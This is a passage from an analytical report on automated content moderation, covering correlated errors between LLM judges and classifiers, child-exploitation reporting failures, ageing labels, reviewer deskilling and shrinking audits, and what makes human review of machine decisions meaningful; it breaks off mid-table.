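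A platform without enough reviewers could have an LLM check the random sample. This helps only as far as the LLM makes different mistakes from the system it is checking. Suppose the LLM can recognise 800 of the same 1,000 violations, leaving aside any harmless posts it wrongly marks as violations.

| How the two systems' misses overlap | Missed violations the LLM finds | Violations neither finds | Measured recall |
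|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 384 | 96 | 52% |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 342 | 138 | 57% |
| The LLM misses only posts the classifier also missed | 280 | 200 | 65% |

In all three rows, the LLM is equally good and the classifier's true recall is 52 percent. Shared mistakes alone make the classifier look better, and they more than double the number of violations that neither system finds.

The correlation in the middle row comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured how often ten LLM judges made the same errors. They found that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same answer when the correlation ρ is 0.21. At that correlation, no number of judges could provide more information than about five independent ones (1/ρ). In up to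 28 percent of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee independent errors, though a classifier and an LLM might have less in common than two LLMs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLMs with specialised models built to score work against written criteria. It reports that LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model, even when set to reason at length, so passing cases from one kind of model to the other improved results only a little. Some of these "errors" may be cases where the human raters disagreed, and the task was grading, so the result may not fully apply to moderation.

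*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. They overrated models from their own company the most. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves, so a platform that uses last year's model to check this year's moderation model could record some of the new model's correct decisions as mistakes. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge against known correct answers, which in moderation usually means careful human labels.

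### New harms and coded speech

In sadistic online exploitation, violent groups find children online and push them to harm themselves, make abuse images or exploit other children. NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports of it in 2025, over 125 percent more than in 2024, mainly because companies reported more. Roblox, a gaming platform, was an exception. It sent 65,000 reports of all kinds that year, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) quotes NCMEC as finding "an extremely low ratio" of reports about these groups compared with what the public was reporting about Roblox.

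Roblox and Snapchat have since added a tag for this kind of abuse to their reports. Neither the complaint nor the response describes how Roblox divided the work between people and software, so we can't attribute the failure to automation. But the case does show why a missing category is hard to detect from inside. A company may handle each case correctly under its existing categories and still have no count of the new harm.

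Coded speech is harder to find because outsiders don't understand it, insiders won't report it, and an ordinary reviewer doing a random audit may mark it harmless. Meta employs former prosecutors and FBI investigators who track the language of exploitation networks and use what they learn to update its detection software.

MediaPost's *Meta: We're Using AI To Fight Child Sex Abuse Ads* (2026) describes a new LLM that Meta trained to detect innocent-looking ads that covertly lead people to illegal content. An LLM may infer the meaning of some coded terms from context, which a list of banned words can't do. But offenders can change their terms, and a platform can only learn how many new ones the model misses if someone who understands them reviews posts the model passed.

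Satire usually causes the opposite mistake, in which a system takes a joke literally and removes it. Systems can also remove posts that quote falsehoods to correct them, like the fact-checker's video that TikTok restored only after a public complaint. These mistakes are easier to discover than missed codes because the author notices the removal.

### Small languages

Every way of noticing moderation failures works poorly in a small language. Few bystanders can read the post, and the platform may have nobody who can judge a report about it. If the language accounts for one post in a thousand, a random audit of 10,000 posts will include only about ten posts in it.

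Public data offer little help in detecting these failures. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements that eight platforms submitted to the EU's database over four months in 2023 and 2024. The database has no field for the language of the content, so researchers can't use it to compare moderation in, say, Slovak and German. Platforms applied 99 percent of their decisions uniformly across the EU and neighbouring EEA countries. Automated decisions were faster than manual ones and less often limited to particular countries. This doesn't prove that software ignores local context, since platforms' own rules mostly apply everywhere and people may handle more of the cases that depend on national law.

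Moderation failures in Slovak are the best documented of any small language, thanks to the campaign group digiQ. It won disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, which shows that fluent speakers who looked for violations could find ones a platform's own review had missed, but languages without such a group have no comparable check.

Google's audit of Maps contributions exposed the low accuracy in Maltese only because it sampled every language separately. If a platform uses one LLM to check another's decisions in Maltese, both models could mistranslate a post in the same way, and the check would miss the error.

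### Patterns across many accounts

Reviewers who judge one item at a time also miss things, especially patterns visible only across many accounts. In September 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 such ads on Facebook and Instagram that year. Most used AI to turn a photograph of a child into abuse imagery. The vast majority promoted AI apps from China, and Meta's advertising partners there had placed several of the ads.

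The ads reached more than 29,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026). Meta had removed about half by 1 September and took down the rest after it learned of them. Each ad alone clearly broke the rules, so a reviewer who saw one should have rejected it. The link between the apps and the advertising partners is more useful to investigators than any single ad, because they can use it to decide where to look next. Finding such links is a different job from clearing a queue, so a platform could keep all its queue reviewers and still have nobody looking for them.

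### Abuse reports that nobody looked at

Private storage has no bystanders. In September 2019 someone opened a Google Drive account, uploaded 156 files and stopped using it within half an hour. Google's software computed a hash for each file, a short code derived from its contents, and all 156 matched hashes of images that Google's reviewers had judged to be child sexual abuse material.

Cases like this depend almost entirely on software. Companies sent NCMEC 21.2 million reports in 2025, while the public sent about 170,000, including about 5,700 from victims. Google has a reviewer open some matched files before reporting them, but not others, as the court explains in *United States v. Lowers*, the case that grew out of this account. A reviewer opened 31 of the 156 files. NCMEC's staff opened the same 31, and a detective in Virginia later opened at least three of the others without a warrant.

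The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but generally not by private companies. Police may therefore repeat a search that a company has already made, as long as they don't go further. Techdirt notes that the reporting form lets companies mark which files they have viewed. Police can immediately open a file that an employee has opened, but if only software has matched the file, whether they can do so immediately depends on the court.

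In March 2026 the appeals court in *Lowers* ruled that police needed a warrant. The Second Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2024, reasoning that a match may justify a warrant but can't replace one. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in July 2026 in *United States v. Brillhart*. A Google reviewer had once looked at the matching image in another user's account, so the court held that the officer who opened the file learned nothing important that Google hadn't already found.

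The disagreement is partly about how much a match proves. The Eleventh Circuit treated two files with the same hash as the same file, since any alteration changes the hash. In *Lowers*, however, Google described its system as finding "exact or very similar" images, and the court had no evidence of how often the software matched different images or how often reviewers had mislabelled the originals. A second look mostly repeats the first if only identical files match, but it can catch mistakes when the matching is looser.

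Police must do the work of getting a warrant for every unopened file they want to see. If they skip it, a court may find the search illegal. A federal judge in Wisconsin ruled in September 2025 that investigators had searched illegally and couldn't rely on having acted in good faith, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District Holds That Investigators Violated 4th Amendment* (2025). But other delays slowed the *Lowers* investigation more than warrants did. The report first went to the wrong county, where it sat for about half a year, and 14 months passed between Google's report and the first interview with the suspect. The *Lowers* court still allowed the evidence because so much had happened between the illegal search and the discovery of that evidence.

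### A million false alarms

Amazon has since provided the kind of error rate that was missing in *Lowers*, though for a different system, which scans public web data for known abuse images before the company trains AI models on it. In 2025 the software found 1,098,047 possible matches, and Amazon reported all of them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376. In its letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that the other 99.6 percent were false positives and that it had retracted those reports.

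Outsiders had almost no way to notice. The images came from the public web, so no user lost an account or had a reason to appeal. NCMEC couldn't check the matches because the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports that NCMEC linked to generative AI in 2025, and many people read the total as a surge in AI-generated abuse. A specialist who corrected that misunderstanding for Stanford CIS in early 2026 still assumed that every report was a match with known images of real victims.

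Amazon knew its matching was loose. It said in January that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Such a threshold is sensible for keeping abuse images out of training data, where deleting a million harmless files does little harm, but it is a poor way to generate crime reports. At 10 to 30 seconds each, people could have looked at all the matches in roughly 3,000 to 9,000 hours, and a random sample of a few hundred would have been enough to reveal the problem.

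The 0.4 percent figure doesn't apply to hash matching in general, because other companies may use much stricter thresholds. Amazon says its reviewers do verify matches at another service, Amazon Photos, which reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. By August 2026, the company had also begun having people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them.

### Reports that police couldn't use

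NCMEC complained to Grassley about eight companies, which sent 81 percent of the reports it received in 2025. The last column of the table comes from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), which summarises NCMEC's August update.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main complaints | Changes by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Poor reports on enticement and trafficking, duplicates | More context for police, duplicates fixed |
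| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Routinely sent unrelated content | Far less unrelated content |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | None usable by police | Human confirmation, source addresses and files |
| Snapchat | over 752,000 | Over 80% unusable, among reports that police gave feedback on | More chat history, evidence of what the offender knew about the child's age |
| Discord | nearly 490,000 | No location or account details for some chats, unrelated gore | Account details, less unrelated content |
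| X.AI | over 135,000 | Over 90% unusable at first | Resubmitted with user details |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | Only 4% gave any location | Location more often included, thousands of reports resubmitted |
| Roblox | over 65,000 | Didn't identify child victims in chats | Better identification of victims |

Many of these failures have little to do with whether a person viewed the content. Confirming that an image shows abuse doesn't add the user's location to a report, which depends on engineering and on what data the company keeps. A reviewer who looked at unrelated content, however, would usually notice that it didn't belong, though not always. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, Discord promised to make sure that its reviewers report only attachments that may show abuse. This promise suggests that people had made some of the mistakes.

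Meta disputed NCMEC's account. It attributed the gore in its reports to a fault in how its software bundled files, and the duplicates to expanded scanning on Instagram. It also said that an error in NCMEC's code had sent low-priority reports directly to police task forces, and that fixing the error cut the number of reports the task forces received about matters other than abuse images by roughly 45 percent.

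A classifier's prediction may be correct and still be useless to police if nobody can explain it. Meta's age classifier sometimes predicted that a user who claimed to be an adult was really a child, and Meta reported the case. Police told Meta that the reports didn't explain the prediction well enough for a judge to authorise a request for records. Meta has since added an explanation, users' profile text and at least 30 messages of conversation to text-based reports.

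In most of these cases NCMEC and the police discovered the failures, because they had to read what the companies sent. The companies had in effect moved part of the reviewing to the recipients. NCMEC says all eight companies have improved their reporting significantly. It credits Grassley's inquiry, although it had raised several of the problems with them before. Most automated moderation has no recipient who must open each result and can take problems to lawmakers.

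### What machines find that reviewers never did

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that reviewers never caught many of these failures either. No platform could hire enough people to open every private file, and users wouldn't accept it if one did. Without hash matching, the 156 files on Google Drive would almost certainly have gone undetected. Software can also compare far more accounts than people can. In early 2025, Meta's specialist teams removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised comments or requests for sexual images, and the company then removed another 500,000 accounts linked to them.

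This argument is largely right for private content and patterns across accounts. Going back to human review alone would miss more abuse and expose more people to it. Matching also spares NCMEC's staff from looking again at copies of an image they have already labelled.

But the software's successes in child protection depend on continued human judgment. Google's matching starts with an image that a reviewer has labelled. NCMEC's analysts look at an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies, and they labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025. Meta's investigators supply the new code words. If those people left, the software would still find copies of images and phrases already on its lists, but it could miss much of the new material.

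## How does the capacity to oversee decay?

A platform that keeps some reviewers can still lose its ability to check its software. The labels it uses to train and test the software go out of date, its reviewers may overlook errors that have become rare, and their skills may fade. Experienced reviewers leave, and a falling error count can seem to justify further cuts. Researchers have directly measured only one of these problems in moderation, the ageing of labels. Most of the evidence on attention and skill comes from medicine, airport security and laboratory experiments, and the effect of error counts on budgets is so far an inference.

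### Labels go out of date

Heise online reported that Meta's LLM moderators learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeals. These decisions reflect the slang, news and evasion tactics of their time. When reviewers stop making new decisions, the platform's test sets become outdated along with its models, so a model can keep scoring well on old posts while it gets worse at judging current ones.

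In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) measured how a moderation classifier ages, using 256,000 reader comments from a German newspaper whose staff check every comment before publication. They trained the classifier on comments up to November 2019 and tested it month by month until June 2020. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 0.66 to 0.47.

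Outdated labels caused only part of that fall. The score of a second classifier, trained on comments from the whole period, also fell, from 0.69 to 0.57, so the later comments were probably harder to judge. The gap between the two classifiers grew from 0.04 to 0.10. That increase is a better measure of ageing, though it may understate the effect because only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test months. The older classifier's score dropped most sharply in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people wrote about. Both classifiers worked from word counts, and the word "lockdown" did not appear in the older one's training comments.

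Labels don't always go out of date this fast. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on five collections of posts and tested each classifier twice, once on posts from the same period as its training data and once on later posts.

| Posts | Time span | F1, same period | F1, later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.83 | 0.66 |
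| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The Chinese collection covers a single subject, which may explain why its labels lasted so well. In the first English collection, recall fell by 17 points and precision by less than 4, so the outdated classifier seems mainly to have missed abuse. Appeals from penalised users wouldn't reveal that, and statistics about the posts may not either, since *DriftGuard* (2026) warns that the overall text can change little while a model misses more of the harmful content.

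LLM moderators may decline more slowly because they rely less on labelled examples. Jin and colleagues tested a 2023 language model on the first English collection, giving it only a one-line instruction. It scored 0.71 on the later posts, compared with 0.66 for the trained classifier, and showed no decline. However, the posts ended in 2016, so the model's training data probably included text written years later. A platform's model, by contrast, has to classify posts newer than its training data.

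*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and reported that most of them got worse. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. But this score also falls when hateful posts become rarer, because the same false-alarm rate then produces more false alarms for every correct catch. One small model apparently called every post harmless, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up half of the sample in 2017 and 29 percent in 2022. If so, GPT-4o caught about 81 percent of hateful posts in both years, and wrongly flagged about 31 percent of harmless posts in 2017 and 36 percent in 2022. Most of GPT-4o's apparent decline therefore comes from hateful posts becoming rarer in the sample.

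Their other experiment is better evidence that new language confuses models. They replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined one of the same meaning, and GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9 percent of the sentences. They also found that a model's ranking on four fixed hate-speech benchmarks didn't predict its ranking on the dated posts. The correlations were slightly negative, though with so few models none differs clearly from zero.

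### Can a model supply the new labels?

A platform without enough reviewers could have an LLM label recent posts. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues tested this on German TikTok comments about immigration in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). They trained small classifiers either on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, or on nearly 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28. The GPT-5.2 labels produced the better classifier in three of four cases, with an F1 score of 0.77 against 0.73 in one of them. With equal numbers of labels, the two sources were about equally good.

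This is a strong result for automation, especially since it spares people from reading abuse. The result was strongest when the model answered two separate questions, whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. An earlier paper, *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), found that classifiers trained on machine labels were worse and less stable, particularly for rare categories. Better models and instructions may have solved some of those problems.

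But classifiers trained on machine labels were more confident when they were wrong. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11 to 30 percent of a classifier's errors came with over 90 percent confidence, compared with 2 to 14 percent with human labels. If a platform escalated only decisions below that level, reviewers would never see those errors. Using machine labels would give the platform fewer errors in total, but a smaller share of them would reach reviewers.

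GPT-5.2 also labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. Hakimi and colleagues could discover this only because they had human labels to compare, and they conclude that people remain essential for evaluation. Their test comments came from the same period as the training comments, so the study doesn't establish whether machine labels become less accurate as language changes.

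*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that LLMs can't keep up with new language because they judge by past language. The paper offers no measurements to support this, and the claim seems too strong if developers keep training models on recent text. A model can learn from such text how people use a new word, but someone still has to decide whether the platform's rules forbid it.

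### Reviewers miss what they rarely see

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, observers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same tendency with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards.

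*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people could tell targets from other items equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare.

Psychologists separate sensitivity from reluctance to report a target by using the hit rate H (the share of targets found) and the false-alarm rate F. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), and reluctance is −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose observers miss 7 percent of targets and raise false alarms on 15 percent of clean images. If they become more reluctant and miss 30 percent of targets, but their sensitivity stays the same, their false-alarm rate falls to about 2 percent. A manager who checked only whether reported violations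 were real would think the observers had improved.

With automated moderation, many of the doubtful posts in the escalation queue still break a rule, but violations are rare in a random audit, and mistakes are rare in a sample of confident machine decisions. TikTok's checks confirmed 97.6 percent of its automated decisions, so a person doing such checks would find a mistake about once in 42 cases. If the checkers overlooked 30 percent of the mistakes, the true error rate would be 3.4 percent instead of 2.4.

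None of these experiments tested content moderators, for whom the effect may be weaker or even reversed. The effect was larger when researchers told people after every image whether they had been right, and auditors may not get feedback that quickly. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that some weak results went unpublished.

Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people had to classify items without feedback. As one category became rare, people widened it to include borderline cases. Deciding whether an insult is hate speech is more like this task than like looking for a knife in a bag. Reviewers of a mostly clean stream might therefore become too strict and wrongly act against acceptable posts, rather than miss harmful ones.

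Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) conclude from an experiment with 60 people that searchers miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, shorter shifts and more varied work might help reviewers catch rare violations.

### Skills fade without practice

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators in automated industrial plants still have to take over when the machine fails, which is the hardest part of the job, but no longer get the daily practice that would prepare them for it. The first operators can rely on skills from their years of manual work, but their successors have no such experience.

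The best-known recent measurement comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The study counted only the colonoscopies they did without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

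The 95 percent confidence interval for the decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random. The patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones, and the season or some other change at the centres could have affected the result, though the decline remained after statistical adjustment.

A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

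| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the study measured their unassisted work. The loss may therefore disappear once they stop using AI.

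However, the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

Learning with AI could even help. In a study of only six people, endoscopists who had trained with computer-aided detection later did better than those who had trained conventionally (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

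There is no comparable evidence for moderation. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) had to simulate a decline in reviewers' accuracy in its hate-speech experiment because its tweet dataset doesn't record how any labeller's accuracy changed over time. Platforms could study such changes with their own records, since they already have people relabel samples of past decisions.

The medical studies apply best to reviewers who see a model's verdict while they judge a post, and less well to reviewers who have stopped reading ordinary posts. These reviewers may keep their judgment but fall behind on current slang and events.

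### Colleagues take their knowledge with them

Job cuts can remove knowledge much faster than lack of practice does, because people who leave suddenly have little time to explain unwritten practices. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports that TikTok cut staff in Singapore in July and mentions further cuts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. An employee estimated that about 20 people in Singapore lost their jobs with immediate effect, according to AsiaOne's *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring* (2026).

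*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at TikTok and Meta affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, while the companies moved part of the work elsewhere. Moving the work preserves some review capacity, but a new reviewer who speaks Spanish may not follow Spanish politics closely enough to recognise a coded insult.

Specialists who know why a rule exists can also find mistakes that ordinary quality checks miss. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, compare labellers both with each other and with subject experts. If labellers often disagree, the policy may be unclear or their training may have failed. If they agree with each other but not with the experts, they have probably all misunderstood a rule in the same way. Anyone who checked only whether labellers agreed with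 each other would mistake this for reliable work.

Cutting entry-level jobs may eventually leave a platform without specialists too. At Pinterest, experienced reviewers oversee less experienced ones. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately, but years later it runs out of experienced people to promote. This is Bainbridge's problem of missing successors.

Reviewers also need colleagues they can escalate cases to, and some Meta employees have described trying to contact teams that no longer exist. Staff figures and employees' accounts document these departures fairly well, but nobody has published a measurement of how much accuracy a platform loses when a specialist leaves.

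### Fewer auditors find fewer errors

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a month and 10,000 of them are wrong. Each auditor checks 1,000 decisions at random, and for simplicity we assume they recognise every error among them.

| Auditors | Decisions checked | Errors found | Errors per 1,000 checked | Errors nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 9,000 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 500 | 10 | 9,500 |
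| 25 | 25,000 | 250 | 10 | 9,750 |

The number of errors found falls by three-quarters although the system hasn't improved at all. If managers treat that number as a measure of quality, they will conclude that they need fewer auditors. Let A₀ be last month's number of auditors and A₁ this month's, and suppose the company adjusts the number in proportion to the change in errors found. Next month's number is then

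A₂ = A₁ × (errors found this month / errors found last month) = A₁² / A₀.

After a cut from 100 auditors to 50, the formula gives 25, then about 12, then 6. A single cut, perhaps made for unrelated reasons, leads to more cuts until almost nobody is left. The count of errors found can also hide a real decline in accuracy. If errors doubled to 20,000 just as the company halved its auditors, the remaining 50 would still find 1,000.

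Counts fall when reviewers leave, as Instagram's did during the pandemic. Platforms may cut audit budgets in response to such counts, but this is undocumented. In Instagram's case, the company understood the cause and brought reviewers back.

The error rate per 1,000 checked decisions is a much better guide, and a lasting fall in it can be a sound reason to audit less. But the measured rate depends on auditors recognising errors when they see them. If they miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, the measured rate will fall faster than the true one.

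### How fast it happens and what rehiring restores

Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others. The table's times for labels, rare errors and skill come from the studies above, and its other entries are judgments based on how each process works.

| | How quickly it can happen | What rehiring would restore |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated labels | Weeks after a sudden event, otherwise months or years | Most of the loss, once people have labelled recent posts |
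| Missed rare errors | Within one session | Little, because new reviewers would see the same mostly clean stream |
| Faded skill | Perhaps three months | Possibly most of it, after practice without AI |
| Departed colleagues | The day they leave | Language skills, but not unwritten history unless former staff return |
| Shrinking audits | One budget cycle | The audits themselves, if someone notices that they are needed |

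A platform that has let its labels age but kept its specialists can recover fairly quickly, because the specialists can train new reviewers and correct their labels. If the specialists have left too, new reviewers have to learn from the written policy and from old decisions, some of which will be wrong or out of date. They can label archived posts, but they may not know what a phrase meant when it was posted.

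### What slows the decay

Airports already use planted test cases. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

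Becker and colleagues tested whether planting extra targets helps people find rare ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, only a tenth of which contained a T. For 50 of the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told them the answer after each extra display. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. Another 52 students saw the extra displays in a single block, where only half contained a T, and improved by about as much. In earlier work, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and the only one that worked also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A platform should therefore plant harmless borderline posts as well as violations.

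Planted cases mainly help reviewers notice similar cases. In another of Becker's experiments, students searched for both a T and an O, and their improvement on each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the planted displays. Planting last year's slurs would probably do little to help reviewers notice new code words.

Planted errors also show how many errors auditors miss. Suppose auditors find 250 real errors among 25,000 decisions and catch 70 of 100 planted ones. If the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones, the sample contained about 357 real errors (250 / 0.7), and the true rate is about 14 per 1,000, not 10. Knowing the auditors' catch rate, a platform could tell whether a falling error count reflects better software or less attentive auditors.

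Rotation, where reviewers regularly judge posts without seeing the model's verdict, might preserve skill, but it hasn't been tested in moderation. The Polish doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI and apparently got worse anyway, so occasional unassisted cases may not be enough. If the Norwegian results apply, longer periods without the model might work better.

Pinterest makes the most developed use of retained specialists, who maintain a reference set of labelled content. Tian and colleagues test the company's LLM on each new batch to check whether it still performs well as what people post changes. They also rerun the same model and prompt on an older, fixed version of the set. Since neither the content nor the model has changed, a different result points to a technical fault. When a policy changes, the experts relabel the set, revealing which decisions the new wording affects.

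Pinterest's software prioritizes items unlike those already in the set, to make good use of the experts' limited time. Because it measures similarity from the images, it could miss a familiar picture that has acquired a new meaning. As a further safeguard, Dobi and colleagues report, Pinterest releases a prevalence figure only if the LLM's labels stay within set limits of the majority decision of three people. Switching from human to LLM labels for this work cut costs by a factor of more than 30, so the company can probably pay for these checks and still save a great deal.

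Companies can break the link between error counts and audit budgets by fixing the number of audited decisions in advance, for each language and type of violation. It also helps if the team being audited doesn't control the auditors' budget. Fixing the number costs money when the system improves, because the company keeps paying auditors who find few errors. The company can then safely audit fewer decisions, provided that planted cases show its auditors would still notice if errors increased.

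## What makes a human review meaningful?

A human review is meaningful when the reviewer is likely to notice a wrong decision and can reverse it. Keeping reviewers and training them well does not guarantee this. Suppose a reviewer opens a suspended account, sees that the classifier's estimated probability of fraud is 97 percent, and confirms the suspension eight seconds later. The platform can truthfully say that a person reviewed the case, but the user gained almost nothing from the review.

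### Five conditions and their tests

Reviewers need five things to do this. A platform, auditor or regulator can check each of them from records or with a small experiment.

| What the reviewer needs | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to overturn | Follow overturned decisions and see whether they stay overturned | Disagreeing with the software lowers a reviewer's performance score |
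| Competence in the language and subject | Compare verdicts with specialists' verdicts, language by language | Reviewers rely on a translation tool |
| The original content and its context | Give a second reviewer the full file and count changed verdicts | The file holds only a score and a policy label |
| Enough time | Compare seconds per case with the length of the material | Reviewers close a three-minute video after 20 seconds |
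| Independence from the machine's answer | Hide the verdict in a random share of cases | Agreement jumps when reviewers can see the verdict |

Reviewers need more than formal permission to overturn a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding the software must not harm a reviewer's career, which is hard to guarantee where managers count cases per hour. Even a little extra work can discourage reviewers from rejecting the software's suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer of them. Because they rejected fewer correct suggestions, their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66. Still, a platform that requires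 a written justification only when reviewers disagree with the software should expect less disagreement.

The same experiment shows why competence matters. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules. Moderation consists largely of applying rules. Language is another obstacle. York and McSherry cite a 2025 report that found that datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili were labelled inconsistently, partly because companies had hired too few people who spoke those languages.

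Even a specialist can't judge a moderation decision without seeing the content. Appeals Centre Europe's default decisions, for example, can favour a user without establishing whether the platform was right. Review time is easier to measure, but it can only show that a review was too quick. In Beck's study, participants spent about 55 seconds on a case whether they judged it correctly or not.

Platforms often look at the override rate, the share of machine decisions that reviewers change. If e is the share of machine decisions that are wrong, H the share of those that reviewers overturn, and F the share of correct decisions that they overturn, then

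override rate = eH + (1 − e)F.

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same rate. The example assumes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong.

| | Wrong decisions overturned | Right decisions overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 45 of 50 | 5 of 950 | 5% |
| Reviewer who guesses | 2 of 50 | 48 of 950 | 5% |
| Reviewer who always confirms | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 0% |

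Planted cases can tell the first two apart, because they measure H and F separately.

Comparing reviewers' decisions with the model's verdict hidden and visible tests whether they judge independently. Suppose a model and its reviewers each get 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions right and make their mistakes independently. When the verdict is hidden, the reviewers agree with the model on 82 of 100 cases and catch 9 of its 10 errors. If agreement rises to 97 cases when they can see the verdict, they catch at most 3 of those errors.

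Seeing the classifier's verdict may still help reviewers and could cut their errors from 10 to as few as 7. But if the platform hides the verdict and sends the 18 cases where reviewer and classifier disagree to a specialist who always judges correctly, only one error remains. Real gains would be smaller because people and models make some of the same mistakes.

### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

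*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to moderation with LLM advice. The researchers asked 450 ordinary users in Germany to report illegal posts in an imitation social media feed and choose the law each post broke. One group worked unaided, another saw a single suggested law with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Each feed had two illegal posts, and the researchers deliberately gave the two groups with AI help wrong advice on one of them.

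| Correct choices | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
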